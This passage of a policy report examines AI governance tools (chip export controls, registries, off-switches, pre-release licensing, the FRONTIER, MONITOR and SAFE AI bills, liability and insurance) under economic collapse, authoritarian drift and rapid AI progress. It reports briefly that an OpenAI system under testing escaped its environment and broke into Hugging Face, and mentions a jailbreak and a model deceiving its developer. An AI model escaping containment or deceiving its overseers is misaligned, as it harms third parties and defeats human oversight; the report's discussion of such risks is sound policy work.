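Rahman's evader is a single organisation that someone could fine or prosecute. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) call this kind of training, in which one organisation coordinates many sites, distributed. In decentralised training, volunteers contribute chips and nobody is in charge. Nobody had achieved full decentralisation when they wrote, but start-ups had trained models with about 10 billion parameters on chips scattered across continents. In one such run, the computers exchanged updates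 only once every 38 minutes, which would make the traffic hard to recognise. A fully decentralised network would have no operator for a regulator to punish, and it could replace any computer that dropped out, so shutting down individual computers would not stop the training.

Kryś and colleagues expect export controls to remain useful for the foreseeable future because the new methods let people use scattered chips but don't reduce the number of chips needed. Large companies can also adopt these methods, and they will still have far more chips than a group of volunteers.

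### Chip supply under pressure

Export controls and registries work best when few companies make the chips. In 2023, fewer than two dozen factories could make even moderately advanced ones. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, dominates production of the most advanced chips, and its only serious competitors are Samsung and Intel.

American policy on selling these chips has been much less stable than their supply. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a worldwide licensing scheme. Four months later, the Trump administration said it would not enforce it. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) reports that in December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25 per cent of the proceeds. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips in the third quarter of 2026, then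 stopped shipping them, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). The November 2026 rule tightened the controls again. Besides covering remote access, it added licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because BIS feared that buyers there were passing chips on. So even a test that assumes continuity should allow for several policy changes.

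Smuggling is extensive. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Diversion and resale* (2026) that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025. Its median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's compute. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000, and the rest is an allowance for smuggling that nobody detected. Trade records are also suspicious. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, as Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* points out. Kondi (2026), in *Covert Compute*, traces other chips to purchases by Chinese universities. Together, smuggled and remotely accessed chips probably make up almost half of China's AI compute, according to Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export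 controls?*

Even with these leaks, the controls have almost certainly kept China from buying far more compute. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China can use about an eighth of the world's AI compute, including smuggled and rented chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that Chinese companies own just over 5 per cent, excluding smuggled chips, and finds that this share has been falling. Leaky controls may be good enough for a country trying to stay ahead, but 660,000 untracked chips would be disastrous for a treaty meant to prevent any dangerous training run, since Rahman's hidden network needed only about 75,000 H100s to reach 10²⁶.

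An AI investment crash would make chips cheaper and harder to track. Bankrupt data centres would have to sell their equipment, and their creditors would want the highest price, whoever the buyer was. In Rahman's model, a hidden network of older A100s that could match the training compute used for Llama 3.1-405B, a large open model from 2024, costs $441 million. If second-hand hardware lost 80 per cent of its value, as the Nasdaq did in the dot-com bust, the cost would fall to about $88 million. Rahman warns that most on-chip controls cannot be added to chips already in use, and that evaders can combine old, unregistered chips with new ones.

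The November 2026 rule covers resales, as Morrison Foerster explains. A firm that bought a failed data centre in Malaysia and began renting its chips to a Chinese company would need a licence above the limit, even if it had played no part in the original export. But BIS would have to notice, and a depression might have cut its staff. Working bankruptcy courts could help, because they make insolvent companies list their assets. A government that already had a registry could check those lists against it, or buy the chips itself while they were cheap.

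A crash would also slow the spread of on-chip controls. They spread only as companies replace old chips with new ones, and companies delay replacements in a slump. The four years Ansari gives for new chips to become widespread could easily stretch to eight.

The political effects of a crash are harder to predict. Nvidia would have fewer customers at home and would press for permission to sell more in China. The government might be tempted to agree, since a 25 per cent share of the $2.4 billion in third-quarter sales would have come to $600 million. Chatham House's *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025) suggests instead that the United States might impose new controls to protect its weakened industry from Chinese competitors, which rely less on private investors. A stress test should include both the loosening and the tightening of controls.

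If China learned to make enough advanced chips, American export controls would lose most of their effect. It seems a long way from doing so. Epoch AI expects Huawei, a leading Chinese chip designer, to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1 per cent by 2028 if it can't buy foreign memory chips. Other researchers rate China's progress more highly. Ansari describes a game-theoretic study in which very strict controls backfire by spurring the rival to develop its own chips, and very lax ones are easy for the rival to evade. Chinese self-sufficiency would not affect a domestic American threshold, but an international registry would then depend on China reporting what its factories made.

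A war over Taiwan could stop most production of advanced chips within days. Export controls would then have few new chips to restrict, and the chips already in data centres would become far more valuable, so smugglers would earn more for each one. A registry of chips set up before the war would become one of the most useful tools a government had, but creating one once the war had begun would be nearly impossible, because governments at war would not tell each other where their chips were. American companies would start with a large advantage in existing chips, and China would have a strong motive to catch up by finding more efficient training methods.

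### Who controls the off-switch

A chip registry gives a government a list of everyone who owns large amounts of computing power, and location checks keep the list up to date. A lawful government could use the list to find smuggled chips or a hidden training run, but one that no longer obeyed its courts could also use it to find newspapers, universities and opposition groups that ran AI models it did not control. Ansari cites earlier warnings that oppressive policymakers could misuse registries.

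Such a government could already send the police to any data centre on its territory, but a raid is public and affects everyone who uses the building. With digital licences, an official could remotely slow one customer's chips to 1 per cent of their speed by not renewing the licence, and the customer might not know whether this was a punishment or a technical fault.

An off-switch would also work in countries where the police have no authority. Countries that import American chips would have reason to object even if they trusted the current US government, because they could not be sure of the next one. They might buy Chinese chips instead, which would reduce the concentration of supply that makes the controls possible. The US government has already used export controls on more than hardware. In June 2026, the Commerce Department used them to force Anthropic to withdraw two AI models.

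Off-switches could cause unintended harm in an economic collapse. If chips needed regular license renewals and the licensing agency ran out of money, the computers of hospitals and banks could slow down along with everyone else's. Designers could avoid this by letting chips keep working when they received no signal from the agency, but then a smuggler could evade the control just by blocking the signal.

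The simplest way to limit abuse is to leave out the off-switch. A registry, location checks and physical inspections would still produce evidence of a violation, which officials would have to take to court. That protects people only while courts work, but a later government would inherit fewer means of control. Chips could report their approximate region instead of their address, and the registry could exempt small owners, though Rahman's results show that an evader can do a lot with many small clusters. Ansari also describes plans for open-source security processors, which outsiders could check for hidden functions.

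Another design would require several governments to approve a large training run or renew a licence, so that no single government could misuse the system. Ansari classes this as speculative, since nobody has built a prototype or settled what happens when a government doesn't respond. Requiring unanimous agreement to keep chips running would let any one government shut down the others' data centres, while requiring it to switch chips off would let an authoritarian member protect its own. A majority rule avoids both problems unless the majority becomes authoritarian, which is a serious possibility when autocracies already outnumber democracies.

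### What a delay is worth

Defenders of compute controls can accept that thresholds erode and still support the controls, because a delay may be valuable. Suppose a small group can secretly buy enough hardware for 10²⁴ operations, which costs about $1.6 million in Rahman's model. An ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would come within the group's reach in a little over four years if the requirement fell 3-fold a year, two years if it fell 10-fold, and just over one if it fell 60-fold. Barnett adds that caps on research might lengthen the delay somewhat, though they would not stop progress.

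A four-year delay would be enough time to develop vaccines, repair insecure software or negotiate a treaty, if somebody paid for the work. In a depression, much of the delay might be wasted for lack of funding. An authoritarian government could use the delay to extend its lead over everyone the controls kept from getting compute.

Governments can also revise thresholds. The AI Act lets the EU update its figure but sets no formula for doing so. Revision can be quick when it does not need a new law. For example, BIS put the November 2026 rule into force three days after filing it and is taking public comments only after that. That speed would be valuable in a rapid transformation, but a government that wanted to restrict its critics' access to chips could use the same procedure.

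Each cut to a threshold is also more intrusive than the last. A threshold of 10²⁶ operations affects a few very rich companies, while one of 10²³ would cover anyone who could run 16 H100s for six months, including many universities. Eventually the regulator would be monitoring ordinary research. *Beyond Training* recommends keeping thresholds as a first screen to identify models for closer examination. Somebody then has to test what those models can do, which takes far more staff and expertise than counting operations.

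## Licensing and approval before release

A licensing requirement stops a company from releasing a model until an official approves it. This can prevent harm that no lawsuit could undo, but it also gives the official power over the company's income. Whatever the future looks like, it matters who can refuse approval and what restrains them.

### How a licence works

A licensing law has to define which models need a licence. These might be models trained above a compute threshold, or models that score above a set level on a test of a dangerous skill. The applicant submits its safety test results, a description of its safeguards and perhaps a plan for monitoring the model after release. Government staff or a government-approved private organisation check this evidence. An official then approves the model, refuses it, or approves it with conditions, such as selling it only to selected customers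 at first. The company can usually appeal the decision within the agency and then to a court. If the model later turns out to be more dangerous than the tests suggested, the agency can revoke the licence.

Small differences in wording affect how much power the official has. If the agency "shall" approve any model that passes certain tests, a company that passes them can ask a court to enforce its right to a licence. If the agency "may" approve the model, the company has a much weaker case.

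The law also has to settle what happens when the agency misses its deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology explains that under OpenAI's proposal for federal testing, government evaluators could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the evaluators ran out of time. A stricter law would treat a missed deadline as a refusal. The choice hardly matters if the agency is well funded and honest, because it will answer on time.

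### Licensing without a licensing law

No US statute requires AI companies to get a licence, but in the summer of 2026 the US government twice decided who could use a new model.

On 2 June, President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order on AI and cybersecurity (Federal Register, 2026). It directs officials to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to "trusted partners". Developers would also help the government choose those partners. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models the framework covers, based on a classified test of their hacking abilities. The order does not authorise any licensing or preclearance requirement, and it creates no rights that a company could enforce in court.

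Ten days later, the government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using two models. Fable 5 was available to the public, and Mythos 5 was the more capable cybersecurity system behind it. To comply, the company switched both off for everyone. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern, but that the company understood officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards. Coleman (2026) writes in *Coleman’s AI Policy Update (August 3–7, 2026)* that the warning reportedly came from Amazon.

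Anthropic replied that the technique had found only a few minor software flaws, which other public models could also find. It argued that applying the same standard to every company would essentially stop new frontier releases. The company had an interest in playing down the problem, but the government did not publish its evidence, so outsiders could not judge who was right.

The legal basis was also secret. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* concludes that it was most likely the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department privately inform a company that it needs an export licence. The department has often done so in letters to firms selling chips to China, but it had never used such a letter so broadly, against a product that had been free of export controls the day before.

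The freeze lasted less than three weeks. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick dropped the licence requirement on 30 June in exchange for security commitments, as The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports. According to Coleman, Anthropic also agreed to strengthen Fable's filters against dangerous hacking requests. Fable returned worldwide on 1 July, while only some American organisations regained access to Mythos.

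OpenAI, meanwhile, had spent a month showing its next model, GPT-5.6, to the government. On 26 June it released the model to a small group of partners at the government's request. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that there were about 20 partners, that the government had to approve each customer, and that OpenAI had not expected such severe limits. OpenAI said this arrangement should not become the long-term default. It released the model to the public on 9 July. A White House official quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) denied that the government had cleared the model, saying that "no such permission is required or granted".

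Officials finished the voluntary framework in early August and kept it secret. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) notes that the public doesn't know the thresholds or the trusted partners. Coleman reports that the framework excludes open models, which anyone can download and modify. In October, Conner called the result a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions* (2026), published by the legal publication Lawfare. It was still unclear which models the framework covered, who had access to it, and whether companies could share their models with foreign governments. Conner works for the progressive Center for American Progress, but *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, which is not progressive, also describes the system as involuntary licensing in practice.

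These events partly test how licensing works under a government that critics accuse of punishing its enemies. The Commerce Department could refuse approval, restrained mainly by negotiation and publicity. Both models were soon available again, and the known conditions concerned security. That counts in the government's favour, although outsiders cannot check whether there were other conditions.

### The Pentagon and the courts

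Anthropic was already in a separate dispute with the Pentagon, which had designated it a supply-chain risk in February. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026), the company had sought assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and argued in court that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk.

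An army would reasonably worry about a supplier that could change a system it relied on. But the designation also punished a company for insisting on terms that the government disliked, and courts have disagreed about whether it was a legitimate precaution or a punishment. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that in August a federal court in California ruled that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September, a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November.

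The two designations rest on different laws, so a ruling against one does not cancel the other. A company can therefore win one case and still lose the business it was fighting for, even if the government obeys every judgment.

### The argument from abuse of discretion

Critics of licensing fear what it would become under authoritarian consolidation. Their argument has three premises:

1. A licensing agency needs discretion, because no fixed rule can say in advance which models are too dangerous.
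2. Officials can use that discretion for political ends.
3. Courts may not correct them.

If all three are true, licensing gives an authoritarian government control over AI companies, and perhaps over what their models say.

Licensing laws are difficult to write without leaving room for discretion. Even a reporting law needs terms that people can argue about. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents, there was still no settled definition of a reportable incident. The July text of *The FRONTIER Act*, from the office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, has a similar problem. Its "critical safety incidents" include a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk", and two honest experts could easily disagree about whether an incident meets that test. A legislature could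 use precise tests instead, but developers would learn to pass them, and the tests would soon be out of date.

Political use of discretion is hard to prove because a refusal made out of spite can look like one made out of caution. Some observers suspected spite in June. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* connects the order to the Pentagon dispute and doubts that officials were seriously frightened by the model. Just Security also found it unclear why the government had singled out Anthropic. But Amazon's reported warning could explain the order without spite, and two weeks later OpenAI, which was not in a public fight with the administration, also had to limit a release. The evidence is stronger in the Pentagon case, where a judge found retaliation.

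Officials who approve releases can influence a model's content without refusing approval. The Center for American Progress notes that Trump has issued an executive order against "woke AI", and says it is easy to imagine secret demands about content as a condition of release. A company that expected such demands might change its model before applying, and a court would then have no refusal to review.

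Courts may not intervene, or may act too late. The Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions made under it from ordinary judicial review, although a company can still bring a constitutional claim. Judges also tend to defer to the government on national security. Litigation is slow as well, and the Pentagon case has lasted most of a year, while GPT-5.6 was in limited release for 13 days and Fable 5 was offline for 19. An authoritarian government might ignore a ruling, but the third premise can hold even if the government obeys the courts.

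*From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, June 2026) gives some evidence on how executive control escapes oversight. It compares six AI systems used for policing, surveillance or war, including licence-plate readers in the United States, facial recognition vans in Britain, Israel's Lavender system and a Chinese platform called IJOP. It traces each system through ten stages, from the original idea to its current use, including who approved it, who tested it and who could audit it. The researchers expected the features that enable authoritarian practices to differ significantly between democracies and autocracies, but found them in both. Centralised systems run by the executive, particularly by security and military bodies, often had no formal oversight. In some cases a human was supposed to check the output, but users complied so poorly that the check had little effect.

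None of the six systems is a licensing agency, and they were chosen partly because public documents in English were available. The study therefore can't show how often oversight fails. But it gives a reason to worry about the NSA's role, since the June order assigns a classified decision to a security agency and gives companies no right to challenge it.

### Would an authoritarian government need a licensing law?

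A government that ignores its courts may not need a licensing law, because it can threaten a company with tax raids, cancelled contracts or arrests. The events of June 2026 support this argument. The US government took an Anthropic model used by hundreds of millions of people off the market in an evening, even though it had no licensing statute and the president's own order disclaimed one. Axios' *AI+ Government* describes a "shadow AI policy" of interventions against particular companies without clear rules.

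Some supporters go further and argue that a statute would protect companies. LawAI, a legal research institute, wants Congress to act quickly because officials are using powers that weren't designed for frontier AI, without due process for the companies affected. The AI company Anthropic also supports letting the government block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law.

A licensing law would still help an authoritarian government in ways that improvised threats do not. Customers noticed the withdrawal of Fable 5 at once, but under a licensing law an official could keep the next model off the market by leaving an application unanswered, and perhaps only the company would know. Every developer would also need approval for every model, so the government would never have to invent a new pretext. Officials who balked at an improvised order might carry out a refusal that the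 statute clearly allowed.

A licensing statute would give companies more protection only if it replaced the government's improvised powers. If Congress created a licence and left export controls as they were, a government that lost a licensing case could still use them to send another private letter. The Center for American Progress recognises this problem and wants safeguards such as court review to apply whichever authority the government uses.

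### Restraining the regulator

The traditional way to keep politics out of a regulator's decisions is to stop the president from dismissing its members at will. Congress gave members of the Federal Trade Commission this protection, and the Supreme Court upheld it in 1935. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Trump administration asked the Court to overturn that precedent, and the justices let the president keep a fired commissioner from returning to office while they considered the case. A cautious designer of an AI regulator would assume that a president can dismiss any member who refuses to cooperate.

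The three main bills in Congress would make little use of whatever protection older commissions still have. All three put the new regulator in the Commerce Department, which the president controls through a secretary he can dismiss. The same department forced Fable 5 off the market.

Another approach is to make the government go to court before it can refuse a license. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court required the censor to carry the burden of proof and to get a prompt ruling from a judge. A licensing law could similarly let a company release its model after 30 days unless the government had persuaded a judge to stop it, so that an official could not punish a critic by leaving an application undecided. Vagle (2026) argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that any system for licensing weights, the numbers that make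 up a trained model, should include free-speech protections even though it is unclear whether weights are speech.

In a rapid transformation, thirty days may be too short to test a model with unfamiliar abilities, and a judge would have to weigh technical evidence under time pressure. The law could allow one extension, with written reasons, but repeated extensions would bring back the original problem.

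Separating the tester from the official who decides would also help. If an independent organisation published its finding that a model was safe, a political refusal would be easier to recognise. However, under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, a Commerce Department official licenses and oversees the testing organisations (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026), so a government could pressure them by threatening their licences. Separation could also leave nobody taking responsibility. Sania and colleagues found that fragmented systems spread accountability among so many parties that abuses became entrenched.

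State governments offer protection against a weak federal regulator. None of the three bills overrides stronger state laws, and the July version of FRONTIER lets state attorneys general sign up to receive incident reports and seek penalties. States don't protect against an unfair federal regulator, because they can't approve a model that the federal regulator has blocked.

The limits that AI companies propose on government may sometimes go too far. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, says the bill would arguably make it legally harder than it is now to stop a dangerous release. After its experience in June, Anthropic has good reason to want limits on the government, but it would also profit from limits that were too tight.

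### A regulator in a depression

Economic collapse would leave the regulator with less money and the applicants in greater need of approval. Regulators can bend the rules for a struggling firm, as happened with IndyMac, a Californian mortgage lender, in 2008. In May, its parent company put new capital into the bank. A senior official at the Office of Thrift Supervision, the federal agency that supervised savings banks, let IndyMac count $18 million of it as if it had arrived by the end of March. This kept the bank officially "well capitalized", so it didn't need a waiver to go on taking certain deposits. The bank failed in July, and the Treasury Department's inspector general revealed the backdating in December.

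The agency also depended on fees from the companies it supervised. A Senate investigation later found that the largest, Washington Mutual, had provided 12 to 15 per cent of the agency's revenue. Washington Mutual failed in September 2008 and JPMorgan Chase bought its banking business, so the crisis left the industry with fewer, larger firms.

An AI regulator could depend even more on the companies it regulates. After a crash there might be only three frontier developers left, and if they paid for the regulator equally, each would provide a third of its budget. Paying for it from taxes would avoid this, but tax revenue would be falling. Even an honest official would hesitate to refuse a model if the refusal might bankrupt its developer, put thousands of people out of work and leave two companies in control of the market. The official might instead accept an old test result, or approve the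 model on condition that the company finished its safety work later, probably without calling either decision a waiver.

Fines would also deter companies much less. The July version of FRONTIER allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. That is already mild for OpenAI and Anthropic, at roughly 2 per cent of a day's revenue for each company at their March 2026 rate of about $19 billion a year. A company close to bankruptcy might ignore the fine, because it could expect to be rescued or dissolved before it paid. A regulator with the power to block a release could use it regardless of the company's finances.

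One advantage of a smaller industry is that there would be fewer models to review. Whether an agency with fewer staff could keep up would depend on whether its staff or the number of applications fell faster. If the agency fell behind, the result would depend on whether the law treated the lack of an answer as approval or refusal. If it meant refusal, companies running out of cash would press hard for exemptions.

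### Reviews that outlast the model

The workload in a rapid transformation is easier to estimate. The average number of models under review equals the number submitted each month multiplied by the length of a review in months. If five developers each submit a model every two months and a review takes one month, the agency will have an average of 2.5 models under review. If AI helps the developers submit models twice as often, the average will rise to five, and every developer will always have a model under review. Faster reviews would solve this only if the agency could still catch new dangers.

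Waiting for approval also widens the gap between the models companies sell and those they use themselves. In early 2026, the best undisclosed models were about two months ahead of public ones, according to the America First Policy Institute. A 30-day review that delayed every release would extend that lead to about three months unless companies also had to stop using their new models internally.

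An unreleased model has already caused harm. Coleman recounts that in July 2026 an OpenAI system undergoing cybersecurity testing escaped its test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. A law requiring approval before release would not have prevented this, because OpenAI was still testing the system. In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked for more examination of models before companies deploy them, internally as well as externally.

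Internal use is harder to license than a release, because it may have no clear starting date. Researchers try out partly trained versions of a model every day. An agency could require approval before a model gets internet access or starts doing research by itself, but it would have to put people inside the company or trust the company to report when that happens.

### FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI

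The bills differ most in what a developer may do while the government is deciding. The table draws on the comparison by Hashim and colleagues. Its entry on FRONTIER's internal models comes from the bill's July version, which Representative Lori Trahan has since revised.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside companies |
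| Power to refuse | Government can block dangerous models | No release without approval | Commerce secretary can block dangerous models |
| Binding federal safety standards | No | Approval regime | Yes |
| Models used internally | Large developers report catastrophic risks | Approval applies to release | Tests before internal deployment |

MONITOR is the most exposed to authoritarian consolidation, because a hostile official could block a model by delaying a decision. To prevent this, the law would have to set a deadline and let the company release the model if the agency missed it. Hashim and colleagues say the bill would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. That would be an improvement if it brought published rules and a right to appeal, but it would also give officials permanently a power they now have to improvise.

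FRONTIER would be harder for a hostile government to abuse, because developers do not need permission for each release, but it would also do less to prevent harm. Without binding federal standards, a developer might release a model even after independent testers found serious problems, unless the government stepped in. In a depression, an understaffed agency might not step in, and in a rapid transformation it might do so too late.

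SAFE AI deals best with rapid transformation. CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, would test models before internal use. It could also limit how fast a company's capabilities grew and require a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues note that these powers would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. But no other bill gives officials so much discretion. An authoritarian government would inherit evaluators inside every leading company, where they might learn about unreleased models and the people building them. A depression could also cut the public budget that pays the evaluators, though private testers could lose their funding too.

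The sponsors say that SAFE AI would combine strong oversight with due process. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, describes the act's emergency power as targeted at models that pose a serious and immediate danger. The commerce secretary would get that power almost immediately, but most of the act's other measures would start only after 18 months. If the length of software tasks that AI can complete kept doubling every three months, it would grow 64-fold in those 18 months. The secretary could therefore halt a model before most of the new safety rules had come into force. Congress could reduce this risk by making each emergency order expire after a few weeks unless a court renewed it.

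## Liability and insurance

Under liability rules, a company can release a model without official approval but has to pay if the model causes harm. Officials therefore can't block a release for political reasons by leaving an application unanswered. But liability prevents harm only if five premises hold, and for each premise, one background future poses the greatest threat.

| Premise | Most threatening future | How it could fail |
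|---|---|---|
| Someone can trace the harm to a developer | Rapid transformation | AI agents from several companies act together |
| A court will hear the claim fairly | Authoritarian consolidation | Judges protect companies the government favours |
| The developer can pay | Economic collapse | The developer is bankrupt |
| The prospect of paying changes what the developer does | Rapid transformation | Winning a race is worth more than the expected bill |
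| There is enough time | Rapid transformation | The harm is irreversible before the first hearing |

If the fourth premise failed, victims might still get some compensation, because a company that had ignored the risk would have to pay, but only after the harm had happened.

### Negligence, strict liability and proof

In a negligence case, the victim has to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. The duty of care that Senate negotiators want would probably work this way. Under strict liability, the developer pays even if it was careful. The SAFE AI Act's rule on models' unintended actions sounds closer to strict liability.

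Courts often judge reasonable care partly by what other companies do. In a rapid transformation, safety practices might change several times before a case came to trial, leaving the court with no settled practice to compare the company's conduct against. Strict liability avoids that problem, but the victim still has to show whose model caused the harm.

Deciding who is liable is fairly easy when one person talks to one company's chatbot. It is harder when a company builds its product on a model that somebody else trained. Character.AI, for example, cut its costs by adapting open-weight models instead of developing its own, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). If such a chatbot harmed someone, the two developers could blame each other. A law could make the company that sold the product pay the victim first and then recover the other developer's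 share, but this would help the victim only if the seller had enough money to pay.

### What a poor company has to lose

If a developer has a 1 per cent chance this year of causing $50 billion of harm, the expected harm is $500 million, but the company cannot lose more than it owns. Its expected bill under strict liability is p × the smaller of H and A, where p is the probability of the harm, H is the harm in dollars and A is the company's assets.

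| Company's assets | Expected harm | Expected bill |
|---|---|---|
| $50 billion or more | $500 million | $500 million |
| $5 billion | $500 million | $50 million |
| $500 million, after a crash | $500 million | $5 million |

Lawyers call a company judgment-proof when it is too poor to pay what a court might order. If a crash reduced the developer's assets from $5 billion to $500 million, the danger would be the same, but the company would have 90 per cent less financial reason to prevent it.

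A negligence rule can work slightly better than strict liability for a company in this position. A safety measure might cost $40 million and halve the risk, saving the public an expected $250 million. Under strict liability, the company with $5 billion in assets would still owe damages after an accident. The measure would lower its expected bill by only $25 million, so the company would not buy it. Under negligence, a court might accept the measure as reasonable care. The company would then avoid the whole expected bill of $50 million, so the measure would be worth buying. A company with only $500 million in assets would not buy the measure under either rule.

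Real managers have other reasons to be careful, including their reputations and the risk of prison. Some developers, such as Google, could also pay a very large judgment. But a start-up's valuation is a poor guide to what victims could collect, because much of that value depends on staff who can leave and growth that may never happen.

### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character.AI, whose users chat with bots that often imitate celebrities or fictional characters, reached a valuation of $1 billion in 2023. In 2024 Megan Garcia sued, alleging that the platform was responsible for the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. Other families filed similar suits, and early in 2026 the company agreed to settle five cases, including Garcia's. CNN's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026) reports that the company filed for bankruptcy on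 12 October 2026 with assets of between $50 million and $100 million.

In a court filing, the company blamed its trouble on high costs, possible litigation liabilities and dealings with regulators. It spent $56.1 million on computing in the first eight months of 2026 and was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, according to its chief executive's declaration, which Bot Mutiny describes based on 404 Media's reporting.

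Character.AI announced in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition had won the auction for its platform with a bid of over $32 million in cash and other consideration. Disney bid $20 million for a licence to some of Character.AI's intellectual property and for certain legal claims. The court planned to consider both sales on 7 and 8 December.

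Those sales would not raise enough to pay everyone. The winning platform bid included $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026), so the two bids total $44.7 million. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* puts the company's debts at more than $50 million. Even if all the money went to creditors, they would get less than 90 cents for each dollar owed. Lenders with collateral and the costs of the bankruptcy are normally paid before unsecured creditors, including people with injury claims. If the company kept losing money at its August rate until the sales closed at the end of December, it would use up more than $20 million, although it may have cut its costs since August. A family whose claim is still open can probably expect only a fraction of it from Character.AI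 itself.

Claimants are also unlikely to get anything from the buyer. The company is seeking to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims, according to the court notice in *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, reports that the buyer's November contract required a court finding that the buyer was not liable for earlier chatbot conversations. That contract was for a lower bid, so the final terms may differ. Selling without the old claims usually raises more money for creditors, since few buyers would take on lawsuits of unknown size. But it also means that a harmful product can stay on the market under a new owner who is not liable for the harm it has already caused.

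The families who settled with Character.AI also had richer defendants to pursue. Duffy reports in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* that the parties to the settlement included Google and Character.AI's two founders, whom Google had rehired. The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* also names the founders personally. If a crash ruined the whole sector, there might be no solvent partner to sue.

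Some remedies don't depend on the company's money. Jones (2026) recounts in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* that attorneys general from 39 states and the District of Columbia have asked the bankruptcy judge to exclude certain sensitive data, and the models trained on it, from the sale. They cite cases in which the Federal Trade Commission made companies destroy models built with improperly obtained data. A court can order a company to delete a model as easily when the company is bankrupt as when it is rich, though deletion would leave less money for the families and other creditors.

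The lawsuits seem to have changed Character.AI's behaviour, though too late for the families. After the suits began, the company added messages directing users to mental health resources and stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its bots. Senators were also investigating the company, so the lawsuits may not be the only cause.

### Damages for near misses

A company cannot pay for a catastrophe whose damages exceed its assets, but it may be able to pay for a smaller accident that reveals the same danger. Weil (2024) proposes punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's actual loss, for harms correlated with uninsurable risks. According to *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), courts and juries would estimate the correlation. Such damages might apply to the July 2026 incident in which an OpenAI system escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face.

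Suppose the $5 billion developer has a 10 per cent chance of a near miss each year as well as its 1 per cent chance of catastrophe. Its expected bill for the catastrophe is $450 million too low. A court could make up the difference by adding $4.5 billion to the damages for each near miss, because 10 per cent of $4.5 billion is $450 million.

The company could just about pay that. After a crash cut its assets to $500 million, it could lose no more than that in a near miss, so its expected cost would be $50 million. Punitive damages also rank behind ordinary debts when a US company is liquidated, so victims might not receive them.

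To calculate the damages, a jury would also have to know how often near misses lead to catastrophes. Nobody knows that rate for AI, and an overestimate could bankrupt a fairly careful company. Proposals for near-miss damages are more convincing for dangers with clear warning signs than for failures that might happen without any.

### Compulsory insurance

If the law required developers to buy insurance, they would pay for some of the risk every year, even if no accident happened. With its own money at stake, the insurer would have reason to inspect a developer's security and charge more for dangerous practices. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) recommends mandatory insurance partly because developers are somewhat judgment-proof, meaning they may lack the assets to pay all the damages they owe. It adds that requiring insurance stops the safest companies from dropping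 out and leaving the insurer with the riskiest ones.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) estimates that the market can provide at most about $20 billion of cover. In the example, a $20 billion policy would have an expected payout, and therefore a minimum premium, of $200 million a year. That is four times the uninsured $5 billion company's expected bill but well short of the $500 million expected harm.

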